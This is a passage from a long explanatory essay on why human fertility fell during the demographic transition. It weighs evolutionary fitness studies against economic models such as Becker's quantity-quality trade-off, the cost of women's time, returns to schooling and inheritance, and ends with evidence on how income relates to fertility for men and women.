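These results compare people who lived at about the same time, so they don't show that women had fewer descendants as births fell over the generations. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* (Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa, 2012) covers 1,947 Finnish mothers who had their first child between the 1880s and the 1970s. Births per mother fell from 5.3 to 2.1. But the number of children who later had children of their own was 2.0 per mother in both the 1880s and the 1950s, because a much larger share of children survived and became parents.

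Liu and colleagues suggest that women were trying to avoid having no surviving children. About 7 per cent of mothers in the 1880s lost all their children before age 15. A woman at that time needed about four births to keep this risk below 5 per cent, but by the 1930s a single birth was enough. On this account, women could safely have smaller families as child mortality fell.

Making sure that one child survives does not maximise a woman's number of descendants. In every decade, Finnish mothers who had fewer children also had fewer children who became parents. Mothers in the 1950s matched their grandmothers' reproductive success, but they could have exceeded it by having larger families, since nearly all their children would have survived. The figures also leave out women who never had children, so they overstate the reproductive success of the population as a whole.

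### Were small families ever better?

Low fertility might still be an old strategy that once left people with more surviving children, but the evidence for this is limited. The long birth intervals of the !Kung seemed to support it, because babies born soon after a sibling were more likely to die. However, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that later studies of hunter-gatherers, including the !Kung, did not find that women who had more children over their lifetimes lost a larger share of them. Among farmers, larger families often did lose a larger share, but only one study had found that the women with the most births ended up with fewer surviving children than women with somewhat smaller families.

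Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder give several reasons why large families are at so little disadvantage. Older children fetched water, minded babies and produced food, and grandparents and other relatives helped. Infections and famines killed many children whom extra parental care could not have saved. Siblings could also become useful allies as adults.

Where sons inherited property, having more brothers reduced the number of children a man had. Among East African herders, a man often needs livestock to marry, and men with more brothers had fewer children. Sisters, who did not inherit the herd, had no such effect on one another. A government land reform in rural Ethiopia provided an unusually good test. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children in families where sons still inherited their land, but siblings made little difference in families that took part in the reform.

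These cases come close to what the adaptive models assume, since a son's inheritance affected how many children he could have. But parents usually favoured one son, for example by leaving him all the land, rather than having fewer sons. It made sense to have spare heirs because so many children died.

A large family can harm each child and still produce the most descendants, as happened in Iceland. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (Lynch, 2016) used a genealogy of 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919. Each additional sibling reduced a person's lifespan by about nine months and their number of children by 0.07. People with no siblings had 2.71 children on average, compared with 2.46 for people with four siblings and 2.04 for people with more than ten.

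A couple with one child would therefore expect about 2.7 grandchildren, a couple with five children about 12, and a couple with twelve about 24. If every additional child lowered the others' fertility by exactly 0.07, a couple with *n* children would have *n* × [2.71 − 0.07(*n* − 1)] grandchildren. That number is highest at about 20 children, which is more than almost any woman can bear. In Iceland, then, the trade-off between the number of children and how well each one did was much too weak to favour small families.

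The best evidence that having fewer children can leave more descendants comes from early Quebec. In *Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity* (2019), Oded Galor and Marc Klemp studied a genealogy of nearly half a million people who lived there between 1608 and 1800. They used the time between marriage and first birth to estimate how easily each couple conceived. The most fecund couples had the most children, but moderately fecund couples had the most descendants after several generations. This measure has an advantage over counting children because couples have less control over how soon they conceive than over when they stop having children.

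The evidence from Quebec therefore shows that Lack's argument can apply to people, but not that modern fertility is anywhere near the level that leaves the most descendants. Couples in early Quebec had large families, so a moderate number of children there was still far more than two.

*The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* (Young, Chesterton and colleagues, 2023) covers an even longer period. It estimates what share of the genes in two Swiss parishes, Linthal and Elm, in 1990 came from each of 2,230 people born there in or before the early eighteenth century. That is a span of about ten generations, long enough for a small family in the earlier example to have overtaken a large one.

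The number of children a person had explained 28 per cent of the variation in these genetic contributions, and the number of grandchildren explained 57 per cent. Children from large families each contributed slightly more on average than children from small families, whereas they would have contributed less if large families had done worse in the long run. This difference could be because siblings helped one another, or because healthier and richer parents had more children and also gave each a better start. Migration adds further uncertainty, because the figures leave out descendants who moved away from the parish and any children they had elsewhere.

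### Could researchers have missed the benefit?

Many researchers now accept that today's low fertility does not maximise fitness. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude this, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) says human behavioural ecologists are changing their approach because of it. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* (2026) cites the Uppsala results as a reason to model parents as maximising their children's economic output. In that model, parents who wanted only as many offspring as possible would spend nothing on education. But the adaptive view still has supporters. *Ecological Evolutionary Demography* describes researchers in the field as expecting people to adjust their behaviour, consciously or not, in ways that tend to maximise their lifetime reproductive success.

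Those supporters can fairly object that Uppsala is one city in one unusual country, and Goodman and colleagues call for similar studies elsewhere. Sweden's welfare state helps poor children stay healthy and start families, so it may remove a disadvantage that large families would face in other countries. The Albuquerque study found much the same pattern in the United States, where the welfare state is weaker, although only over two generations. Fertility is now lowest in East Asia, where parents compete intensely over education, and the Nordic results may not apply there. But for a South Korean couple with one child to have as many descendants as a couple with three, that child would need to leave three times as many as each of the other couple's children. None of the modern studies found an advantage close to that large.

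A more general problem is that researchers can't assign family sizes at random, as they can with birds. Suppose having four children instead of two would halve each child's prospects in any given family. If the couples who choose to have four are also richer and healthier, their children may do as well as anyone else's, and the harm will not show up in the data. Goodman and colleagues adjusted for social position and found a straight line among both richer and poorer families, but they could not adjust for everything. However, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder point out a bias in the other direction. Parents who lose a child often have another, so where child mortality is high, deaths can cause large families as well as result from them. This makes large families look more harmful than they are.

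The age at which people have children could also matter. In Uppsala, people from higher-status families had their first child at 27.2 on average, compared with 25.8 for people from lower-status families, and their descendants also tended to start later. Having children early is an advantage in a growing population, but in a shrinking one it can make a family line dwindle sooner. If each generation is 80 per cent as large as the one before, a line with 27.2 years between generations keeps 44 per cent of its size after a century, while a line with 25.8 years keeps 42 per cent. This gain is far smaller than the loss from having two children rather than four.

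Disasters are the hardest possibility to rule out, because a study can miss them completely. The Uppsala data run from 1915 to 2009, a period in which Sweden had no famine and did not fight in either world war. Boone and Kessler could be right that high-status families will do better in the next great crisis, but the rarer such crises are, the larger the survival advantage must be to make up for having fewer children. If two lines start at the same size, and one averages two surviving children per person while the other averages three, the second will be 7.6 times as large as the first after five generations and 58 times as large after ten. A crisis every ten generations would therefore favour the line with fewer children only if its members were more than 58 times as likely to survive.

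The smaller line would also have to keep its high status until the crisis came. In Uppsala, the size of the family that cohort members grew up in explained 2.0 per cent of the differences in their education, but only 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren. At that rate, one couple's decision to have a small family would give their descendants almost no advantage in a crisis two centuries later. Roughly one in four members of the cohort had no children, so they would have no direct descendants even if a crisis spared only the rich.

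## Can prices, wages and schooling explain the fall on their own?

Economists usually explain the fall in births by asking how income, wages and the cost of raising children affect parents' choices. They take parents' preferences as given and don't ask what people evolved to want. Gary Becker started this work in 1960. Doepke (2014) recounts in *Gary Becker on the Quantity and Quality of Children* that many people thought economics had little to offer here, because families had fewer children as they got richer, which looked like a fading taste for children. Becker ruled out changes in taste from the start, so the explanation had to be a change in parents' circumstances.

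Child deaths fell along with births. Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, reports that white American women averaged 4.55 births around 1870, and that 3.41 of those children lived to the age of five. By 1920 the figures were 3.17 and 2.88, so births had fallen by 1.38 but surviving children by only 0.53. Births then fell to 2.12 by 1935, and about four fifths of that fall was in surviving children. Prices, wages and schooling are needed mainly to explain this later kind of fall, in which parents raised fewer children as well as losing fewer.

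### Why richer parents might choose fewer children

Becker compared children to cars. When people get richer, they mostly buy a better car rather than more cars. He suggested that parents similarly care about both the number of their children and their "quality", meaning how much they spend on each child's health, schooling, bedroom or music lessons.

Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, turned this into a budget:

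I = nqπ + yp.

Here I is income, n is the number of children, q is the quality of each child, π is the price of one unit of quality for one child, y is everything else the family buys, and p is its price. Because n and q are multiplied together, another child costs qπ, and one more unit of quality for every child costs nπ. Another child therefore costs four times as much for parents who spend 40 on each child as for parents who spend 10.

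Suppose a couple's utility from children is 2√q − 12/n, so that each extra child adds something, but less than the one before. If π is 1 and they have 36 to spend on children, they do best with four children at 9 each. If they have 72, they do best with two children at 36 each, which gives them a utility of 6, compared with 5.8 for three children at 24 each and 5.5 for four at 18 each.

The richer couple have the same tastes as before. If the costs of another child and of better care had stayed fixed, they would have had more children and given each better care. But once they spend 36 on each child, treating a third child the same costs another 36. Becker and Lewis concluded that births can fall as income rises even when parents would otherwise want more children. They thought this likely because they expected demand for quality to rise much faster with income than demand for numbers.

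Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, points out that parents choose most of the cost of children themselves and could have spent less on each and had more, so it is misleading to say that they have few children because children cost so much. Lam also notes that having fewer children makes it cheaper to do more for each, and that doing more for each makes another child more expensive. A small change in costs can therefore cause a large fall in births.

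The causal evidence, however, suggests that extra income alone does not reduce births. *The Economics of Fertility* (Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues, 2022) reports that studies isolating an increase in men's income from other differences between couples usually find that births rise. A windfall seems to enlarge families slightly, although Becker and Lewis showed that in theory it could shrink them. So if economic growth reduced births, it probably did so through something that came with higher incomes, such as better pay for women or a greater reward for schooling.

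### The cost of a mother's time

An hour that a mother spends with her children costs her the wage she could have earned. Doepke and colleagues show how this can reduce births. Suppose a couple could earn m + f if both worked full time, where m is the man's wage and f the woman's. They devote a fifth of that sum to children, and each child takes a fifth of the mother's time, which costs f/5. The number of children they can afford is then

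n = (m + f)/f = 1 + m/f.

Couples have 3 children when women earn half as much as men, and 2.25 when women earn 80 per cent as much. American women's pay rose from less than half of men's to about 80 per cent over roughly a century. If men's and women's pay both double, the number of children doesn't change, because the couple's income and the cost of the mother's time rise together. If only men's pay rises, couples have more children, which fits the evidence on men's income.

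The baby boom after the Second World War gives a partial test. Schooling kept rising while births rose too, so parents choosing more children over more schooling for each can't explain the boom. Doepke, Hazan and Maoz proposed that many American women who took jobs during the war kept them, and that younger women who faced this competition for work married and had children earlier instead. They found that births rose more in states that had sent more men to war. Brodeur and Kattan found that this result did not always hold when they allowed for differences between the states. But in counties with higher casualty rates, more women of childbearing age had jobs in 1950, and fewer had babies. Both results fit the theory, although deaths in the war also left fewer men to marry, which would have reduced births by itself.

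Cheaper childcare provides a cleaner test, because it lowers the cost of the time a child takes without changing the mother's wage. Low-skilled immigration made childcare and housekeeping cheaper in American cities. Furtado and Hock found that highly educated women had more children in cities that received more of these immigrants.

Lam's data from Brazil and South Africa show the limits of this explanation. In Brazil in 1984, married women with eight years of schooling had over three fewer births than women with none. In both countries, working women with eight years of schooling earned about three times as much as those with none. If higher wages were drawing women away from childbearing, more of the better-schooled women should have had jobs, but the share who worked was just over 30 per cent at both levels of schooling.

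Lam thinks that schooling made mothers better at raising healthy, educated children, so they had fewer and did more for each. As he would expect, 15-year-olds whose mothers had more schooling were further ahead at school. But he compares different women at one time. Women who stayed at school longer may have come from families that already wanted fewer children, or may have come to want fewer at school.

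### Schooling, child labour and old age

Parents gain more from sending children to school when schooling raises the children's later earnings by more. In another of Doepke and colleagues' models, this return to schooling matters more than the level of wages. Suppose parents devote half of their potential earnings to children. Raising each child takes time worth a tenth of those potential earnings, and each unit of schooling per child costs another twentieth. The parents' utility from children is ln n + γ ln(1 + e), where n is the number of children, e is the amount of schooling each child gets and γ is the return to schooling.

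When γ is 0.5, the parents have five children and buy no schooling. When γ is 0.8, they have two children and buy three units of schooling for each. They devote half of their potential earnings to children in both cases. A general rise in wages does not change these choices in this model, because teachers' pay rises too, so schooling costs the same share of earnings.

To test this, researchers need something that makes schooling more valuable without making parents richer. Doepke cites Bleakley and Lange's study of a campaign to eradicate disease in the American South in the early twentieth century. Healthier children could benefit more from each year at school, and Bleakley and Lange found evidence that parents had fewer children and invested more in each. This is the best causal evidence for the theory, because the campaign raised the return to schooling before families changed their choices.

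Children who go to school also stop earning. Suppose a child costs 10 a year to keep and earns 6, for a net cost of 4. If the child goes to school instead, the net cost rises to 10, even if the school is free. Doepke and colleagues note that children's work once brought in a substantial part of many families' income, and that compulsory schooling and bans on child labour ended this. The arithmetic is convincing, but the argument rests on household accounts and models. Laws against child labour also tended to coincide with new schools, rising wages and falling mortality, so their separate effect is hard to measure.

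The evidence on pensions is weaker still. If parents rely on their children to support them in old age, savings and public pensions remove one reason to have children. Goldin counts the growth of capital markets and social insurance among the reasons for falling births. But Galor and Moav (2002), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, leave this motive out of their theory. They note that other animals have offspring without any prospect of such support, and that some studies contradict the idea. French births began to fall long before France had a general public pension, so pensions can't have started the fall there, though they may have helped to keep births low afterwards.

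### Technical progress as the common cause

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, try to explain why the return to schooling rose. They start from an argument by the economist Theodore Schultz. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children can learn all they need by watching their parents. When methods keep changing, their parents' knowledge goes out of date, and children gain more from an education that helps them judge new methods.

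In Galor and Weil's model, technical progress raises births by making families richer, but it also lowers them by raising the return to schooling, which leads parents to have fewer children and spend more on each. For most of history, progress was too slow to make schooling worthwhile, and any gain in output went into a larger population. The larger population produced more new ideas, which gradually sped up progress. Eventually parents began to educate their children, and educated children sped up progress further. The effect of schooling on births then came to outweigh the effect of income, and births fell.

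The English figures roughly fit this explanation. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born between 1801 and 1805 to 5.2 years for those born between 1852 and 1856 and 9.1 years for those born between 1897 and 1906. Annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Galor and Moav add that births fell at about the same time in western European countries with quite different incomes, which suggests that their shared pace of progress mattered rather than how rich each had become.

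The economic explanation fits France badly, because births fell there first even though the country was behind England in both industry and schooling. England is a weak test of the explanation. Schooling there more than doubled while births did not fall. Galor and Weil can explain this by saying that higher income still had the larger effect, but a model that allows births to rise or fall as schooling spreads is hard to prove wrong.

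Galor and Moav added natural selection to this account. In their model, people inherit a stronger or weaker taste for quality in their children. While everyone is poor, the children of parents with a stronger taste for quality earn more and can afford larger families, so the stronger taste spreads. As it does, education and technical progress speed up until sustained economic growth begins. Everyone then becomes rich enough that income no longer limits family size. From that point, the people who care most about quality have the fewest children, and their share of the population falls.

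In *Economic growth and evolution*, Collins describes simulating this model with two biologists. The type with the strong taste for quality peaked at just under 5 per cent of the population and then declined. Collins calls natural selection "a sideshow" in the model, because the fall in births comes mostly from the other 95 per cent, who begin to educate their children once progress is fast enough. So even if Galor and Moav are right about how the economy took off, a change in inherited tastes does not explain why most couples had fewer children.

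VoxEU's *Biocultural origins human capital and growth* cites the advantage of moderately fecund couples in early Quebec as support for the theory. But how soon a couple conceives depends largely on their bodies, so the results don't show that anyone inherited a preference for educating children.

Such a taste would be difficult to detect from births and schooling alone. In the example with five children and two, suppose parents also differ in how much weight they give to their children's skills. That weight multiplies γ, so parents who care more about education would make the same choices as parents who face a higher return to it. The same figures could therefore reflect new tastes or new circumstances.

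### Does another child mean less schooling for the rest?

If parents have fewer children so that they can invest more in each, an unplanned extra child should leave less for the others. Twins help separate this effect from other differences between large and small families, because a couple who planned a third child and had twins have one more than they intended.

Whether an extra child reduces the schooling of the others seems to depend on the country. Doepke and colleagues report that Rosenzweig and Wolpin found that twin births reduced children's schooling in India, and that Rosenzweig and Zhang found a similar effect in China. But Black, Devereux and Salvanes found a negligible effect in Norway once they allowed for birth order, and Angrist, Lavy and Schlosser also found little or no effect in Israel. Doepke's explanation is that most rich countries provide free or nearly free schooling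 and restrict child labour, so parents don't have to take one child out of school to feed another.

This is a reasonable explanation, and it would mean that the trade-off was strong when births first fell, since European countries were then more like India than like present-day Norway. But the twin studies measure schooling, not everything else parents provide. A Norwegian couple with an extra child may have less time for each child even if none of them leaves school earlier. And as *Rationed Fertility* points out, an extra birth need not reduce quality even in theory. It makes quality more expensive, but parents can also adjust their other spending. A finding of no effect is therefore weaker evidence against Becker and Lewis than it seems.

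The twin studies also test the trade-off in the less useful direction, measuring how schooling changes when the number of children rises unexpectedly. The theory of the transition depends on parents having fewer children when schooling becomes more worthwhile. Bleakley and Lange tested that directly, but only in one poor farming region.

### Why births have kept falling in rich countries

The patterns that Becker and his successors tried to explain have partly disappeared. Doepke and colleagues find that richer countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy nations, had lower fertility than poorer members in 1980 but slightly higher fertility by 2000. The correlation between women's employment and fertility across these countries went from −0.5 in 1980 to about 0.75 a decade later. The researchers argue that when families can buy childcare, a mother's high wage helps pay for children as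 well as raising the income she gives up by caring for them herself. Fertility is now lowest where women find it hardest to combine a career with a family.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Are We Really in a New Era of the Economic Analysis* disputes how general this reversal is. It finds that the correlation between fertility and women's employment becomes more negative as more countries are included, and that the positive link appears only within western Europe and comes almost entirely from Scandinavia. The institute campaigns for marriage and larger families, but its objection is fair, because a pattern that depends on a few similar countries could have many causes.

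Goldin keeps the economic method but centres it on the bargain between men and women. She argues that women have gained control over their education, work and childbearing, but need to know that a father will do his share. Suppose a graduate earns 50 more than she would in an ordinary job, and will lose that premium if she has a child with a man who turns out to be unreliable. If a child is worth 30 to her, she will have one when half of men are unreliable (an expected loss of 25), but not when 70 per cent are (an expected loss of 35). Goldin thinks this is why births fell so far in countries such as South Korea, Italy and Spain, where the economy changed faster than men's role at home. Her comparison covers only twelve countries, which also differ in housing, schools and religion.

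Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, doubt that costs explain much of the recent fall. They cite a review of about two dozen studies in which payments worth 10 per cent of a household's budget raised births by 0.5 to 4.1 per cent. On the highest estimate, giving $8,500 to every American household with a woman of childbearing age would raise the fertility rate from 1.62 to 1.69. If the effect stayed proportional to the payment, reaching 2.1 would take payments of about 70 per cent of household income. Longer paid leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria had no effect on how many children women eventually had.

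Costs still have some influence. In Brazil, a lottery randomly determined who got access to housing credit and when. People who won it in their twenties ended up with more children than people who won it in their thirties. Weak responses to subsidies also don't prove that costs played little part in the original fall. Kearney and Levine themselves note that a woman may already have committed to a career and a way of life by the time a payment arrives. A benefit for new parents can't easily undo those earlier choices.

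*Beyond the Degree* (Adamecz, Lovász and Vujić, 2024), a British study that followed people born in 1970 until they were 46, provides more direct evidence against a simple cost explanation. If a degree reduces births by making a woman's time more valuable, it should do so for all graduates. But graduate women with a graduate parent had about as many children as women without degrees, while women who were the first in their family to graduate had 0.17 fewer children on average than other graduates. Jobs, money, partners and health did not appear to explain this gap, but attitudes to having children, self-esteem and whether the women's own mothers had worked might. The study is observational, but it is hard to see why the value of a graduate's time would depend so much on whether her parents went to university.

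Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, therefore add social norms to Becker's model. They argue that parenthood matters less to young adults now than it did to earlier generations. In a 2023 American poll that they cite, 71 per cent of adults said that a career they enjoyed was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while 26 per cent said the same of having children. A poll from a single year can't show a change over time, though, and much of the case for a shift in priorities is that income and prices leave so much unexplained.

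"Shifting priorities" could also mean two things. Kearney told OPB (*As women have far fewer babies, the U.S. and the world face*, 2025) that people like children as much as they used to but have more alternatives, such as careers and leisure. Becker's approach still works in that case, because people's tastes are the same and their options have improved. But if young adults have learned from those around them to want a different kind of life, their preferences have changed, and a theory that takes preferences as given can't explain why.

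### What the economic account takes for granted

Even where the economic account works well, it depends on assumptions about what parents want. Lam remarks that if Italian women had six children each today, economists could explain that just as easily, since richer people usually buy more of what they like. He finds that the theory rules out only one outcome, a fall in both the number and the quality of children as income or schooling rises.

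The result depends heavily on the tastes assumed for the couple with 36 or 72 to spend. If n and q swap places in their utility function, they have many more children with 72 than with 36, and spend less on each. Nothing in the budget makes one set of tastes more likely than the other. Becker and Lewis chose theirs because people who get richer tend to buy better cars, but natural selection acted on how many children people had, not on how many cars they owned.

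Collins makes a similar objection to Galor and Moav, whose model includes selection but gives everyone a taste for consuming more than they need to survive. People without that taste could spend the surplus on raising more children and would soon outnumber the rest. Lam suggests that parents' tastes formed among hunter-gatherers, when investing more in a child could pay off in descendants, and that the far higher returns to education today lead parents with the same tastes to take that investment to an extreme. He admits that this explanation, too, could fit almost any birth rate unless someone specifies the tastes in advance.

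With 72 to spend, the richer couple could have provided for eight children as generously as the poorer couple provided for four. They have two because their utility function gives so much weight to how well each child is provided for, and economists assume that function rather than derive it.

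## Did people evolve to seek wealth and standing, and do these still bring children?

The couple with 72 to spend stop at two children because they care so much about how well they provide for each one. To explain why natural selection would produce such parents, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, who led the Albuquerque study, thinks that people evolved to keep investing in a child's abilities for as long as this is worthwhile, and that in a modern economy it stays worthwhile for a very long time. Other anthropologists emphasise property, and argue that people evolved to want wealth and standing because these used to bring more descendants.

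Researchers developed these theories when richer people in industrial countries seemed to have no more children than poorer people, and often fewer. Since then, studies have linked income records to birth records for whole populations. In several countries, they show that richer men have more children than poorer men, and that the same is increasingly true of women. The theories therefore have to account for a different pattern from the one they were developed to explain.

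### Investing in children's skills

Kaplan's theory is about embodied capital, which means the skill, knowledge, health and strength that investment builds up in a person. In *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility*, Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) treat growing and learning as investments that use resources now and bring a return later. A mother can put food and time into her own body, into the children she has, or into another child. Selection favours whichever division leaves the most descendants.

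On this theory, foragers gained a great deal by investing in their children. Hunting and gathering take years to learn, so children whose parents fed and taught them for a long time became adults who brought home more food and could raise larger families. But the gains eventually shrank, because a fifth meal helps a hungry child far less than a second, and another year of lessons adds little to the catch of a boy who can already track and shoot well. At that point his parents did better to have another child. They hardly had to plan this, because a woman's food supply and breastfeeding largely determined how soon she conceived again. Parents who invested in each child until more investment made little difference would have had roughly the number of children that left them the most descendants.

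Farmers depended more on land. Kaplan and Lancaster think modern labour markets resemble foraging more than farming, because people again get ahead through what they have learned and can move to wherever there is work. But the returns to learning now stay high for much longer. In 1958, American men with graduate schooling earned roughly 2.3 times as much as those with only elementary schooling, and by 1990 the ratio was above 3.5. Falling mortality also made schooling a safer investment, since an educated child was more likely to live long enough to use it. And parents can always spend more on a child, for example on sports, hobbies or better clothes. Parents who follow the foragers' rule now rarely reach the point where more investment stops making a difference, so they have few children.

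A simple model illustrates the argument, though it is not Kaplan's own. Suppose a couple divide their resources, E, equally among n children. A child seems to need spending of at least c to have any prospects, and its prospects improve as spending rises above that. If each child's prospects are 1 − cn/E, the couple maximise

n(1 − cn/E).

Another child adds to the number of children but lowers the prospects of all of them. The two effects balance when 1 − 2cn/E = 0, so the best number of children is

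n = E/(2c).

A forager couple with E = 12 and c = 1 do best with six children, who get 2 each. A modern couple might have twice the resources, so E = 24, but a child seems to need 6 because a good job takes many years of schooling. They do best with two children, who get 12 each. If they had six, they could give each child 4, twice what the foragers gave, and with modern medicine all six would survive. But 4 is less than a child seems to need, so these parents would think none of the six had any prospects.

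The two couples follow the same rule, and both spend 2c on each child. The modern couple have a smaller family because c has risen sixfold while their resources have only doubled. For foragers, c would have been close to what a child needed to survive and find a mate, whereas for modern parents it is closer to what a child needs to earn a good living. Selection has not had time to adjust people's wants to that difference.

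In group discussions in Albuquerque in 1991, several Hispanic men from large families recalled that this standard had risen. When they were growing up, it was acceptable for several children to share a bedroom, but now each child needed a room. Kaplan and Lancaster admit that very little is known about how such standards develop. This is a serious gap, because the rise in c explains the whole fall in births in the model.

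Kaplan and Lancaster also had to explain why people who earned more did not have more children. In their model, a couple with twice the resources (E) and the same investment per child (c) would have twice as many. Their answer is that educated parents are better at educating children. They cite a study in which children had heard six million words by age three if their mothers were professionals, three million if their mothers were working class, and one million if their mothers were on welfare. Children who start school knowing more also learn faster there, so well-off parents get more from each further investment and invest more in each child. If c and E both double, the number of children stays the same. Kaplan and Lancaster suggest that the rich have fewer children than the poor early in the transition, and that the difference disappears as public schools and health care reach everyone.

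In their American data, more educated women had fewer children. Among women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, high school dropouts had 2.77 children on average, those with a high school degree 2.22, those with a bachelor's degree 1.95 and those with a graduate degree 1.43. But nearly all of this difference came from marrying later and waiting longer after marriage to have children, and some women who waited had fewer than they wanted. The theory explains why women would spend years on their own education, but it doesn't follow that those with graduate degrees chose to have fewer children so they could provide more for each.

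### Wanting what children can inherit

Parents can leave their children a herd or a farm, but not their skill at hunting. In *For Love or Money*, Rogers (1995) asks what selection would favour when people inherit wealth. He points out that a parent can't maximise both the number of children and the children's wealth. He also argues that it makes no sense to equate fitness with the number of children, because parents with many children may have lower fitness than parents with fewer but wealthier ones.

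Selection would favour wanting land over wanting children if land limited the number of grandchildren. Suppose a couple have 16 hectares to leave, and each heir can raise one child for every two hectares. The couple will have eight grandchildren whether they leave the land to one heir or divide it among eight. Having another child would not add a grandchild, but acquiring two more hectares would, so selection would favour parents who wanted land and had at least one heir.

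Suppose each extra hectare adds less than the last, so that the number of children an heir can raise is the square root of the number of hectares. A single heir with 16 hectares raises four children. Four heirs with four hectares each raise two children apiece, or eight in total. Parents who cared only about keeping the estate together would leave half as many grandchildren as parents who divided it among four heirs. In general, a desire for wealth can replace a desire for children only if the number of children heirs raise grows at least in proportion to what they inherit.

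The anthropologist Ruth Mace modelled how customs of inheritance and family size might evolve together. In her models, children need inherited wealth to marry. If a herder has 40 animals and each son needs 10 to marry, he can find wives for four sons. If brides' families start to ask for 20 animals, he can find wives for only two, and if raising each son costs another five, only one. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains that Mace's early models showed that the best number of children can in principle fall very low when marriage and raising children both become more costly.

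The herder with one son is maximising his number of married sons, so his behaviour still serves his fitness. The mismatch arises when parents in a market economy keep building up wealth for each child even though their children could marry and have families without it. This accumulation has no natural limit, because a family and its rivals can always get richer.

Kaplan and Lancaster suspect that this kind of mismatch is much older than industry. In fifteenth- and sixteenth-century Portugal, noble families kept their estates together by favouring the eldest, and placed some younger sons and daughters in monasteries and convents. These children could replace an heir who died, but if he lived, most of them would leave no descendants. Kaplan and Lancaster write that wealth held outside the body "may be the critical environmental condition" to which evolved human psychology responds badly. On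 this view, the mismatch began with herds and fields, and modern economies made it much worse by giving people many more ways to use wealth.

In *The demographic transition: are we any closer to an evolutionary explanation?* (1998), the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed three evolutionary explanations for low fertility: ordinary biological trade-offs, cultural change and a maladaptive response to new conditions. She judged that the evidence and the new models pointed to a psychology that evolved to maximise material wealth. She argued that in modern conditions people with this psychology would have far fewer children than would maximise their fitness.

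Taken literally, Borgerhoff Mulder's verdict is too strong. People who wanted only wealth would have no children in a rich country, where children cost a great deal and earn almost nothing for their parents. In *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016) compared the family sizes of Americans born between 1957 and 1964 with those that would arise by chance if everyone had the same underlying birth rate. Far fewer people than expected had no children or only one, and about twice as many white Americans as expected had exactly two. Stulp and colleagues think this shows that many people actively want to become parents and that a norm of two children is widely shared. A more plausible version of the verdict is that people want wealth and standing as well as children, and have fewer children to get them.

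### Richer men

Wealth and rank once allowed some men to have enormous numbers of children. Kaplan and Lancaster list royal harems of between 4,000 and 16,000 women in India and China. Inca law set the size of a man's harem by his political rank. High-status women could also use wealth to have more children. Breastfeeding delays conception, so European women who hired wet nurses could give birth almost every year, while the wet nurses had children about four years apart. Ordinary wealth usually went with more children too, although *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* notes that some of the historical evidence is less clear.

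The link is weaker in industrial countries, but it has not disappeared. Nettle and Pollet (2008) found that British men with higher incomes had more children, because men with low incomes were more likely to have none. Across cultures, they found that selection on men's wealth was weakest in industrial countries and strongest in subsistence societies where many men had several wives. Even in industrial countries, this selection was at least as strong as the selection biologists have reported in field studies of other species.

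The sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft found that in the United States, husbands with higher incomes had more biological children. She writes in the Institute for Family Studies' *The More Things Change* that this was also true among men with at least one child, so childlessness among poorer men does not explain it. Her result is compatible with the British one. A sample of husbands leaves out most of the men who could not find a partner, and poor men may be especially likely to lack one.

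Income seems to have become a much stronger predictor of whether American men ever marry. The Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich* cites an analysis of US census data by the anthropologists Martin Fieder and Susanne Huber. Among men aged 46 to 55, income explained 2.5 per cent of the variation in whether those born between 1890 and 1910 had ever married, and around 20 per cent for those born in 1973. Part of this link may be due to marriage and fatherhood raising men's incomes, since employers may treat married men and fathers better, and fathers may work harder to support their families.

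The most complete data come from Sweden. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, used tax registers to add up the incomes of people born from 1940 to 1970 between the ages of 20 and 60. Earlier studies often measured income in a single year, which can be a poor guide to lifetime income. A future surgeon and a future shop assistant may earn much the same at 25, and a mother may earn little in the year after a birth but much more later. Among men in every cohort, the number of children rose steadily with lifetime income. Much of the difference was due to the low incomes of childless men. Incomes were highest among people with two to four children and somewhat lower among those with five or more, who made up less than 1.5 per cent of the population.

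Other Swedish data bear on the aptitudes that Vining included in "endowment". In *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, Kolk and Barclay linked the birth records of 779,146 men born between 1951 and 1967 to the intelligence tests they took for military service. Men with the lowest scores had the fewest children. Kolk and Barclay also compared brothers, which removes the effect of everything brothers share, such as their parents' wealth. Compared with men of average score, men in the lowest group had 0.58 fewer children and men in the highest group had only 0.14 more.

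Most of that difference is therefore at the bottom of the scale. Kolk and Barclay suggest that poor health and trouble finding a partner could explain why the lowest scorers had so few children. Among the Inca, by contrast, the men at the top had far more children than everyone else. Swedish men with plenty of resources don't use much of them to have more children, although having too few keeps some men from becoming fathers.

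### Richer women

The evidence for women is more mixed. Nettle and Pollet found that British women with higher incomes had fewer children, and Hopcroft found the same among American wives. In Hopcroft's data, men with higher-earning wives also had fewer children, while women with higher-earning husbands had more. If the same inherited traits help both sons and daughters to earn more, the daughters' lower fertility could cancel out the sons' higher fertility.

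But a woman may earn less because she has children, rather than have fewer children because she earns more. Stulp and colleagues could examine this because their American survey had interviewed the same people repeatedly since 1979. Women with higher lifetime incomes had fewer surviving children. Among white women, those with a low income in one year were more likely to give birth the next. Income two or three years before usually didn't predict a birth, except that women with a higher income three years before were more likely to have a first child. This pattern is consistent with women cutting their hours during pregnancy and then taking unpaid leave.

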